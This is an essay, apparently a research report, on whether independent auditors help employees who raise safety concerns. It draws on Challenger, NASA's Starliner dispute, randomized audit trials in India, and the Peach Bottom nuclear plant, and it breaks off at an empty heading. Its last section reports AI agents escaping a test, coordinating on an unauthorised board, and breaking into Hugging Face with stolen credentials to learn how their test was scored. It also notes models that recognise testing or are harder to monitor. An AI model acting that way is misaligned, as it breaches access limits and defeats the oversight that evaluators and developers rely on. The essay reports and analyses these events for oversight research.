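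Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Thiokol's engineers opposed the cold launch rather than accepting it as normal, but their bosses overruled them under pressure from a customer. McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), also describes managers at NASA and Thiokol being untruthful after the accident, which is hard to explain by shared habits of thought. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the programme's managers about the constraint on launches, but the commission found that nobody outside Marshall knew of it.

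Both accounts may be right about different parts of the story. Vaughan explains well why hardly anyone fought over the O-rings in 1984, and Perrow explains better what happened on 27 January 1986. Where staff have gradually accepted the damage, an outside reviewer can help by not being used to it and asking why a seal that shouldn't erode keeps eroding. An ordinary compliance audit would probably miss the problem, since the signed waivers would all be on file. But when engineers are already objecting, an outsider who notices the same problem adds little, and they need a reviewer who can stop the launch.

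### The technical authority that NASA built

NASA set up its Independent Technical Authority in early 2005, shortly before the shuttle flew again. The chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to senior engineers responsible for particular systems. A new Administrator, Michael Griffin, reorganised it within about a year. The power to approve technical requirements and waivers then ran mainly through the engineering departments of NASA's centres, whose staff answered to the centre directors. Safety and medical staff had similar chains of authority.

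Griffin's arrangement gave engineers less independence than the board had asked for. They didn't work for the project manager, which was an improvement on 1986, but they depended on centres that wanted projects to succeed and bring in work. NASA's rules also later allowed a project manager to go ahead "at risk" while a disagreement was still being escalated, as long as the next level up knew. The arrangement's advantage was that engineers at the centres knew the hardware and could join an argument early. A small group in Washington might have been more independent, but it might also have been the last to hear about problems.

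NASA also wrote into its project management rules that a person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or formally dissent. The dissenter puts the disagreement in writing, both sides confirm the facts, and the disagreement goes up level by level, to the Administrator if necessary. Boisjoly and Thompson could have used this process, since it would have taken the decision away from Mulloy and Reinartz. But it requires dissenters to put their names to their objections, and Rocha couldn't bring himself to do that even in an email.

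The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, founded in 2003, is a gentler option. It runs its own tests and analyses of difficult technical problems, and any NASA employee can ask it to look at one. Headquarters funds it, not the project under review. It can't stop a launch, and its staff work for NASA, so it is external only to the project. But test results like these would have helped Boisjoly a great deal when he was asked for numbers he didn't have.

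### Launching over two objections in 2006

The new arrangements faced a public test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight since Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go" at the final review because foam might still break off around some brackets on the fuel tank. Griffin listened to their objections and decided to launch. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

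This was a great improvement on 1986. Both men put their objection in writing, it reached the head of the agency, the public knew about it before the launch, and they kept their jobs. They chose not to appeal because, if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. Griffin similarly argued that he was risking a vehicle more than a crew. He wanted to avoid a rush of flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010.

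A safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, any more than 24 successful launches proved that the O-rings were safe. But unlike Moore and Aldrich, he knew what risk he was accepting. The episode was less encouraging for people lower down. A few days before the launch, Charles Camarda lost his post as director of engineering at the Johnson Space Center. He told colleagues in an email that he had lost the job because he refused to give up his place on the team managing the mission.

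### The Starliner dispute

The dissent system faced a harder test with Boeing's Starliner, a capsule that carries astronauts to the space station. Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it couldn't move forward. The crew got four of them working again and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the two astronauts could safely come home in it.

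At the time, reporters heard rumours of heated debates and formal dissents. According to The Space Review, NASA officials replied that the agency had not yet made a decision, so there was nothing to dissent from. They were correct about the procedure, but it leaves a gap, because managers can push a group towards an answer for weeks before anyone makes a decision that an engineer can formally oppose.

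NASA eventually decided to bring the capsule back empty, and its officials called the decision unanimous. Steve Stich, the programme manager, acknowledged some tension in the final discussions but said, "I would not characterize it as heated". In February 2025, NASA set up an investigation team, which conducted 66 interviews. Its report, published a year later, includes the recollection that "There was yelling in meetings", according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Some staff also felt that NASA had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe.

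The dispute tested the technical authority directly, with mixed results. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces an extract in which the investigators described how the technical authorities and other NASA groups felt ignored by the programme's leaders. It took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. One interviewee thought there was no point in objecting, because a leader was "driving in one direction". Roberto recognised the pattern from studying the Columbia accident with two colleagues.

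The objectors still prevailed, unlike Boisjoly and Rocha. They had a separate chain of command that could insist on more analysis, months to decide because the capsule was docked, and a SpaceX capsule that could bring the crew home instead. It's hard to say how much the technical authority contributed. According to the investigators, some managers may have carried over a habit from the shuttle era, when there was often no alternative to accepting the risk of bringing the crew back.

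Starliner landed safely without its crew in September 2024, so they would have survived the trip. But another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control the capsule in one direction. If that one had failed too, anyone on board would have died.

The years before the flight fit the pattern Vaughan described. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier test flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the investigations of those flights had often stopped short of the cause and accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. But the interviews also show that people with more power got their way. Roulette reported for Reuters that NASA officials' fear of Boeing leaving the programme had influenced their decisions. The schedule made this worse, because for 41 months of one five-year period the first crewed launch was supposedly less than six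 months away.

### Scrutiny when nobody has died

The Starliner flight was a near miss, so NASA wasn't forced to accept an independent inquiry as it had been after losing two crews. Under NASA's rules, a serious failure in flight can count as a mishap, and the most serious class of mishap requires an independent investigation. NASA didn't declare a mishap during the flight. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that declaring one soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide on the crew's return.

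That declaration helps a dissenter because it brings in reviewers while the decision is still open. But the people who can make it may be the ones who least want reviewers. In its report on 2025, the panel therefore asked NASA to require timely declarations, according to NASA. NASA classified the flight as a mishap only in February 2026, when it published the investigators' findings. In its announcement, NASA admitted that it had let its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering decisions.

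Isaacman was unusually frank and blamed leaders at every level up to the Administrator. This was probably easier because he hadn't been running NASA in 2024. He promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details when reporters asked what it would involve. He also said the capsule would not carry another crew until NASA understood and corrected the causes of its faults.

### Where these bodies stand in 2026

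The advisory panel is still active, and the Columbia accident strengthened its position. All of the panel's members resigned in September 2003 amid criticism that it had achieved too little, but Congress later required its annual reports to cover NASA's safety culture and whether NASA was following the accident board's recommendations, according to NASA. Ordinary staff can also influence the panel, whose report for 2024 drew partly on talks with NASA's employees and contractors and on watching decisions being made (Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, 2025).

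The panel is worried about the technical authority, and its report on 2025 gives four principles for it: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and steady support from leaders (summarised in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*). Resources look the most at risk. Budget cuts would reduce NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The agency is also buying more of its spacecraft as a service. It did this with Starliner, and the investigators thought its "hands-off" approach had left it knowing too little about the vehicle. This limits the technical authority, because engineers can't refuse a waiver over a problem that the contractor hasn't shown them.

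NASA recently acted on one of the panel's warnings without an accident forcing it to. In February 2026 the panel urged NASA to re-examine Artemis III, which was supposed to land astronauts on the Moon. Two days later NASA announced major changes to the Artemis programme, and Artemis III is now a practice flight in Earth orbit. Isaacman said that NASA was already moving towards these changes, so the panel may have had little to do with them. The panel's support would at least have made them easier to defend.

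The first landing has moved to Artemis IV, planned for 2028, and the panel is concerned about that plan too. Smith (2026) reported in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* on 22 October that the panel would soon formally recommend re-examining the mission. The landers must refuel in space, which nobody has yet done with the supercold propellants they use. Precourt said the panel had heard that one landing would need propellant from 22 launches, though SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the figure at six to eight.

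Precourt also pointed out that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, and isn't asking the companies to show that a lander can take off from the Moon and return to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants astronauts to land before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

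## Does it matter who hires, pays and hears the outsider?

Challenger, WorldCom and the 737 MAX are poor evidence of how often outside scrutiny works, because people investigated them only after something had gone badly wrong. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met an international standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by emergency exits that were locked in violation of the standard. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, mention the fire to show what is at stake when auditors miss a problem. Audits that prevented such deaths, for example by persuading a factory to unlock its exits, probably didn't make the news.

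Suppose employees take 100 valid safety concerns to outside auditors. The auditors get 80 fixed, and five of the other 20 end in disaster. The five accident reports will describe only failures, although the auditors succeeded four times out of five. If the auditors had got only 40 fixed, there might have been 15 accident reports instead of five, but each would have described much the same kind of failure.

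Studying disasters also makes dissenters look more reliable than they are, because there is no public inquiry when a launch goes well despite an engineer's mistaken objection.

These cases are still good evidence of how a concern gets lost, since investigators can read the emails and question the people involved. But to learn how much the choice of auditor matters, researchers need to compare many workplaces, including those where nothing went wrong. Ideally, the kind of auditor each workplace gets would be assigned at random.

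### Auditors whom the factory can't choose

Researchers ran such a trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

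Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half the plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
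- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Audits under the old system were very inaccurate. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. One would expect this pattern if auditors were inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

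Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that they hadn't chosen and that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest auditors joining the new system.

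Average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is fairly modest compared with the differences between plants. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

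The average fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the average fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise when the bonuses started. The trial's two years may also have been too short for collusion to develop between auditors and the engineers checking them. Better auditors also can't solve the problem of missing reports, and about 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit report in the first year.

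This reform went much further than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left the choice of auditor with a committee of the company's own board. In every existing market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. They estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but stressed that these figures were tentative.

### Why doubling the inspections achieved so little

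The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat at the same time, published as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate at which the regulator's own inspectors visited some plants, and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

In an earlier draft, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator did not find more of the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

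The regulator already had some idea of which plants were dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimated that half the plants normally received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Most of the extra random inspections therefore went to plants with smaller violations, which the regulator seldom punished severely. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

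The audit reform worked better than adding inspections because it gave the regulator more accurate readings from the plants it was willing to punish. The extra inspections mainly produced more evidence of violations that the regulator was inclined to tolerate.

This complicates the case for using random inspections to protect informants, because an inspector who picks factories at random will often visit the wrong ones. Regulators probably need both kinds of visit. The trial also found that even the Gujarat regulator's targeted inspections relied on poor information about which plants polluted most. The people who ran the plants' treatment tanks could often have told the regulator. Neither trial tested tips from employees, but if good targeting can triple the effect of a visit, a reliable tip should be very useful to an inspector.

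Random inspections did more good in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or the firms' survival, although a study of this size could easily miss a small rise in closures.

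The two inspection studies may have reached different results because they made different comparisons. In California, one group received a random inspection and the other didn't. In Gujarat, the regulator was already visiting many of the plants, and the trial only made its visits more frequent. A manager may learn more from a first visit in years than from a second visit in six months. Putting a guard on a machine may also be much cheaper than cleaning up a textile plant's waste water.

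### Who pays the auditor, and who is on the team?

Short and colleagues studied the companies that check suppliers' factories for large retailers and brands. They analysed 16,795 audits that one such company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

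The auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. This fits Tirole's point about favours building up over time, but returning auditors may just look for the same problems they found last time.

Training made a difference too. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a team member with a postgraduate degree made no significant difference.

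All-male teams recorded the fewest violations. All-female teams recorded about 6% more and mixed teams about 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that most of the factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors. If that explains the difference, an auditor's ability to get employees to talk can affect the report as much as who pays for it. But none of the managers the researchers interviewed at auditing companies said they considered gender when choosing a team. They mostly looked at who was available and spoke the right language.

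This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trials because nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, which rules out lasting differences between factories, but something else might have changed when the supplier started paying. They also counted the violations that auditors recorded, without an independent check like the one in Gujarat, so a longer list could mean that the auditor noticed more or was fussier.

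### What can a dissenter infer from these studies?

None of the researchers measured whether an employee had raised a concern, whether managers listened, or what happened to the employee afterwards. They studied how outsiders and companies behave, so any conclusion about a dissenter's power has to be inferred from that.

| Study | What it measured | A reasonable inference | An inference that goes too far |
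|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trial in Gujarat | The accuracy of auditors' readings, and pollution | Auditors are more likely to report a problem if managers can't choose or pay them | Employees felt safer telling those auditors about problems |
| Inspection trial in Gujarat | Inspections, citations and compliance | More visits do little if they miss the worst problems or nobody punishes what they find | Random visits can't protect informants |
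| Inspections in California | Injuries, costs and firms' survival | An inspection can make work safer even if nobody complained | An inspection after a complaint would have the same effect |
| Supply-chain audits | Violations that auditors recorded | Who pays for an audit, and who conducts it, may affect what it records | Every extra violation was real, or the factory fixed it |

The best-supported inference is that a concern is more likely to make it into the final report if managers don't choose and pay the auditor. In the speak-up model, this should raise p, the chance that decision-makers heed the concern. But the Gujarat plants cleaned up mainly when they faced a severe penalty, so an honest report won't help much if nobody with power is willing to act on it.

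The studies offer no evidence about r, the chance of retaliation. Independent auditors might increase it, because a manager who can't put pressure on the auditor may put more on the employee. The FAA couldn't control the pay of Boeing unit members, which shows that an outsider's independence doesn't automatically protect employees.

The accuracy bonuses would also be hard to copy in some fields. An engineer can check an audit of a factory's wastewater by measuring the water again ten days later, but an auditor's opinion that a new design is safe enough is much harder to check, particularly if the feared accident is rare.

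### Private warnings to the chief executive

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, evaluate each plant, rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and report privately to the company's chief executive. INPO can't shut a plant, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can, but it can get a company's peers to put pressure on it. Insurance gives INPO's reports extra weight. For example, the industry's insurer required copies of Philadelphia Electric's INPO evaluations as a condition of cover.

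Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sent the company's board a 12-page letter describing three years of warnings. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Austin, 1988).

An INPO evaluation in December 1984 found that the plant's performance was declining, and INPO told the company's top executives at a meeting afterwards. The evaluators also found that plant managers were reluctant to enforce high standards because they thought headquarters might overrule them. A year later INPO gave the plant its worst rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive when they met the evaluators that INPO sent another letter. Pate also met Everett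 and Austin privately in April 1986.

The company responded with an improvement programme and a new manager to oversee the plant. INPO raised its rating to 4 in November 1986. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff were already sleeping on shift at about that time.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, but nothing improved, so they went to the NRC. The NRC received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the plant to shut down a week later.

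Pate summarised interviews from the company's internal investigation, including allegations that operators had played video games and had paper ball fights in the control room. On one occasion, everyone in the room was reportedly asleep.

The engineers did well on the first two questions of the report's three-part test. Their concern reached a body that could act and did so within a week. Because they worked for a contractor, Philadelphia Electric had less control over their careers than over those of the plant's own staff. Their evidence was also unusually easy to understand. A sleeping reactor operator is harder for executives to defend than a lack of "accountability", which they can dispute for years.

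### Who finally heard INPO?

The shutdown gave INPO a wider audience. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan was unlikely to produce lasting change because headquarters hadn't changed.

Austin disagreed. In September he told Pate that an outside consulting firm had found the problems were confined to the plant. The firm's president called Pate the next day to say that the problems began at headquarters, and that he had told Everett and Austin so weeks earlier. Pate didn't accuse anyone of lying, but he saw this as another sign that the executives couldn't face the problem. A few days later the executives told the NRC's commissioners that the plant was mostly to blame, and the commissioners didn't accept it.

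In December the company at first refused to let INPO read its internal interviews. Pate insisted, and an INPO manager found that the interviews described worse behaviour than the company had admitted. In his January letter, Pate asked for copies to go to every director, the insurer, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC.

Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but accepted that senior management had responded inadequately. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March the company chose a new president from outside and announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988). The plant stayed shut until 1989, at a cost of about $250 million, including the company's share of a record $1.25 million fine,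 according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO had identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, but for most of that time it was reporting to executives who were part of the problem. Its warnings seem to have had much more effect once the board, the insurer and the co-owners could read them. It's hard to know how much the new audience mattered, since the company was also losing money every day the plant stayed shut. The NRC had also tried persuasion. It criticised the company's "defensive attitude" in June 1986, and its chairman met Everett privately that November, but neither step fixed the problem.

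Peach Bottom is also subject to the selection problem. If a private warning from INPO led another chief executive to fix a plant in 1985, there may be no public record of it. The case therefore shows that a private report can fail when the person who receives it is part of the problem, but not how often that happens. Pate's letter is also INPO's account, and INPO had an obvious interest in showing that it had given plenty of warning. Confidentiality may make people more willing to talk to INPO's evaluators, and a chief executive may find it easier to accept criticism that won't appear in a newspaper.

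Pate complained that the company's recovery plan had so many independent monitors, advisers and committees that it would weaken the managers who were supposed to run the plant. He also thought the six General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse, because the operators resented having outsiders in the control room. He may have been right, but without those engineers the NRC might not have learned that the operators were asleep.

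Twenty years later, in March 2007, a former employee wrote to the NRC's inspector at Peach Bottom about security guards sleeping on duty and working too much overtime. The matter became a public controversy only after a New York television station obtained videos of the guards asleep, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Letter to NRC Chairman Klein regarding security*. The plant's owner then fired the security contractor.

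## What has happened between AI lab safety staff and outside evaluators?

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outsiders investigating how OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with those outsiders. OpenAI says all three researchers violated its rules on sensitive information.

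### Outside testing before the summer of 2026

Outside testing of AI models began as a voluntary arrangement, and it often came late. OpenAI dates its support for independent evaluations to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. A year later METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, assessed GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI had already released a version that produced only text. The findings could still affect the release of other features, but they could not delay that version.

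METR said some of its early testing took place entirely under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. It also tried to correct the impression that it officially oversaw AI companies and would tell the public if it saw something alarming.

The tests covered more subjects over time. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of cyberattacks, laboratory work and scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. But outsiders still often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures and controls, not only on the model. And a model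 may recognise that it is being tested.

Late testing also does little to help internal safety staff. A researcher who is worried in March about how colleagues are using an unreleased model gets no help from an evaluator who arrives in August to test the finished product.

METR got more access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of the AI agents that the four companies were using internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether redactions hide trade secrets or important findings.

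### METR investigates the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They were looking for information they needed for their task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. It gave information to two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent investigation.

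METR published its report on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

This was a cross between a hired audit and an accident inquiry. Like the National Transportation Safety Board, METR started from an incident and published what it found. But it is a private organisation that can't issue subpoenas, so it depended on OpenAI for its evidence.

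US senator Richard Blumenthal asked about this in a letter to Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, supplied only one week of data and limited other access. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks.

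Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused METR or Redwood anything they requested, why the data it provided covered such a short period, and whether the two groups had seen complete logs. He also asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. OpenAI had announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that this would become an independent committee of its board. Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September.

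If the *Times* was right, the one-week limit was a serious weakness. An investigator can reconstruct an attack from a week of records but can't tell from them how long the agents had been misbehaving. Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. An outside reviewer would need older records to follow up that remark.

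Enron also limited what its law firm could examine, and the firm gave it a reassuring letter. METR's findings embarrassed OpenAI and alarmed a senator despite the limit, but it is unclear how much more METR would have found without it.

The investigation depended on insiders too. Korbak was the technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Korbak had meanwhile posted on X about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal cited the post as evidence that OpenAI had disclosed Astra was "less monitorable", meaning that bad behaviour is harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. No public evidence connects the post to Korbak's dismissal three weeks later.

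Blumenthal argued that the episode showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

### The promises of September

Altman made his promise three days after Blumenthal's letter. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was responding to a pledge by Anthropic, a rival AI company, to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI lab with some of the access its employees have.

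The promises were part of a wider call by AI company leaders to "pace" the development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment to give evaluators employee-like access across training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warned that the evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

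An embedded evaluator appeals to a dissenter mainly because the evaluator can hear concerns early. METR became involved in the Hugging Face incident only after the break-in. An evaluator already working inside the company might have heard an employee's concern while the company could still change the test.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several signatories worked for groups that hoped to do such evaluations, so they had an interest in generous terms, though they also knew what the work required. They set out five conditions:

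- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Companies embed more than one organisation, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can talk to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
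- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding has to survive such conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own highly privileged employees get, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

The second condition could help a dissenter a great deal, because an evaluator could report that the company's own staff disagreed about a risk. The fourth would stop a company from suing an evaluator over an unflattering report, but it would not protect the employee who had told the evaluator where to look. The signatories did say their list was incomplete.

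On 22 September OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partners and set no terms of access.

### Three dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three replied a week later in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise on or oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described what each of them had been doing.

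All three had worked closely with people outside OpenAI. Korbak had dealt with METR and had studied why models like Astra were becoming harder to monitor. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, where she helped run the programme that produces safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. These connections made them useful go-betweens, but also gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to care about what they passed on.

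Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He also said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In the letter, the three argued that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them.

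Wang's case involved an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. Her messages and the executive's appeared in one inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. By her account, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

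Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with the managers above him, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

They also denied leaking details of Astra's design to *The Information*, which had published an article about it on 1 September. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Rumours also circulated about a board-level memo, but the three wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond.

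### What OpenAI said, and what it left out

OpenAI responded on 9 October. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

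The two sides contradict each other less than they first appear to. If Korbak sent METR something without permission, both could be truthful in saying that he was fired over his communication with METR and that OpenAI fired him over sensitive information. Wang agrees that she opened a message she shouldn't have seen, so either she and OpenAI disagree about how serious that was, or OpenAI knows of something else.

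OpenAI and the three researchers mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the company was writing some of them during the investigation. Dated copies of the policies and a list of what each researcher shared, with whom, and who had approved it would do much to settle this. When Forlini reported on 9 October, OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons.

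OpenAI may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting other employees' privacy or keeping the information itself secret. It also has a reasonable case for strict rules, because a company that invites outsiders in has more chances to lose valuable secrets and can't let every researcher decide alone what to hand over. But people outside OpenAI can't tell whether it enforced a rule that everyone understood or used a vague one against three inconvenient employees.

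On the three-part test, the concern about monitoring reached people who could act, if Balesni's account of his talks with directors and executives is right. Outsiders can't tell whether it changed any decision. All three researchers lost their jobs, but the evidence so far doesn't justify calling this retaliation.

Their colleagues can be affected without knowing the answer to that question. Wang said what lesson she thought they would draw: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The letter described former colleagues as afraid to speak. This account comes from three people with an obvious stake in the matter, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff like the one Boeing ran in 2016.

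OpenAI already had a policy against retaliation, and in April 2024 it had introduced an anonymous hotline. The policy confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC and the California Attorney General's office. This helps someone who wants to report a violation, but it is less useful to an employee in Korbak's position, whose job is to answer a private evaluator's questions and who has to decide how fully to answer.

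The three therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR, or to give evaluators much less access.

### The agreements of November

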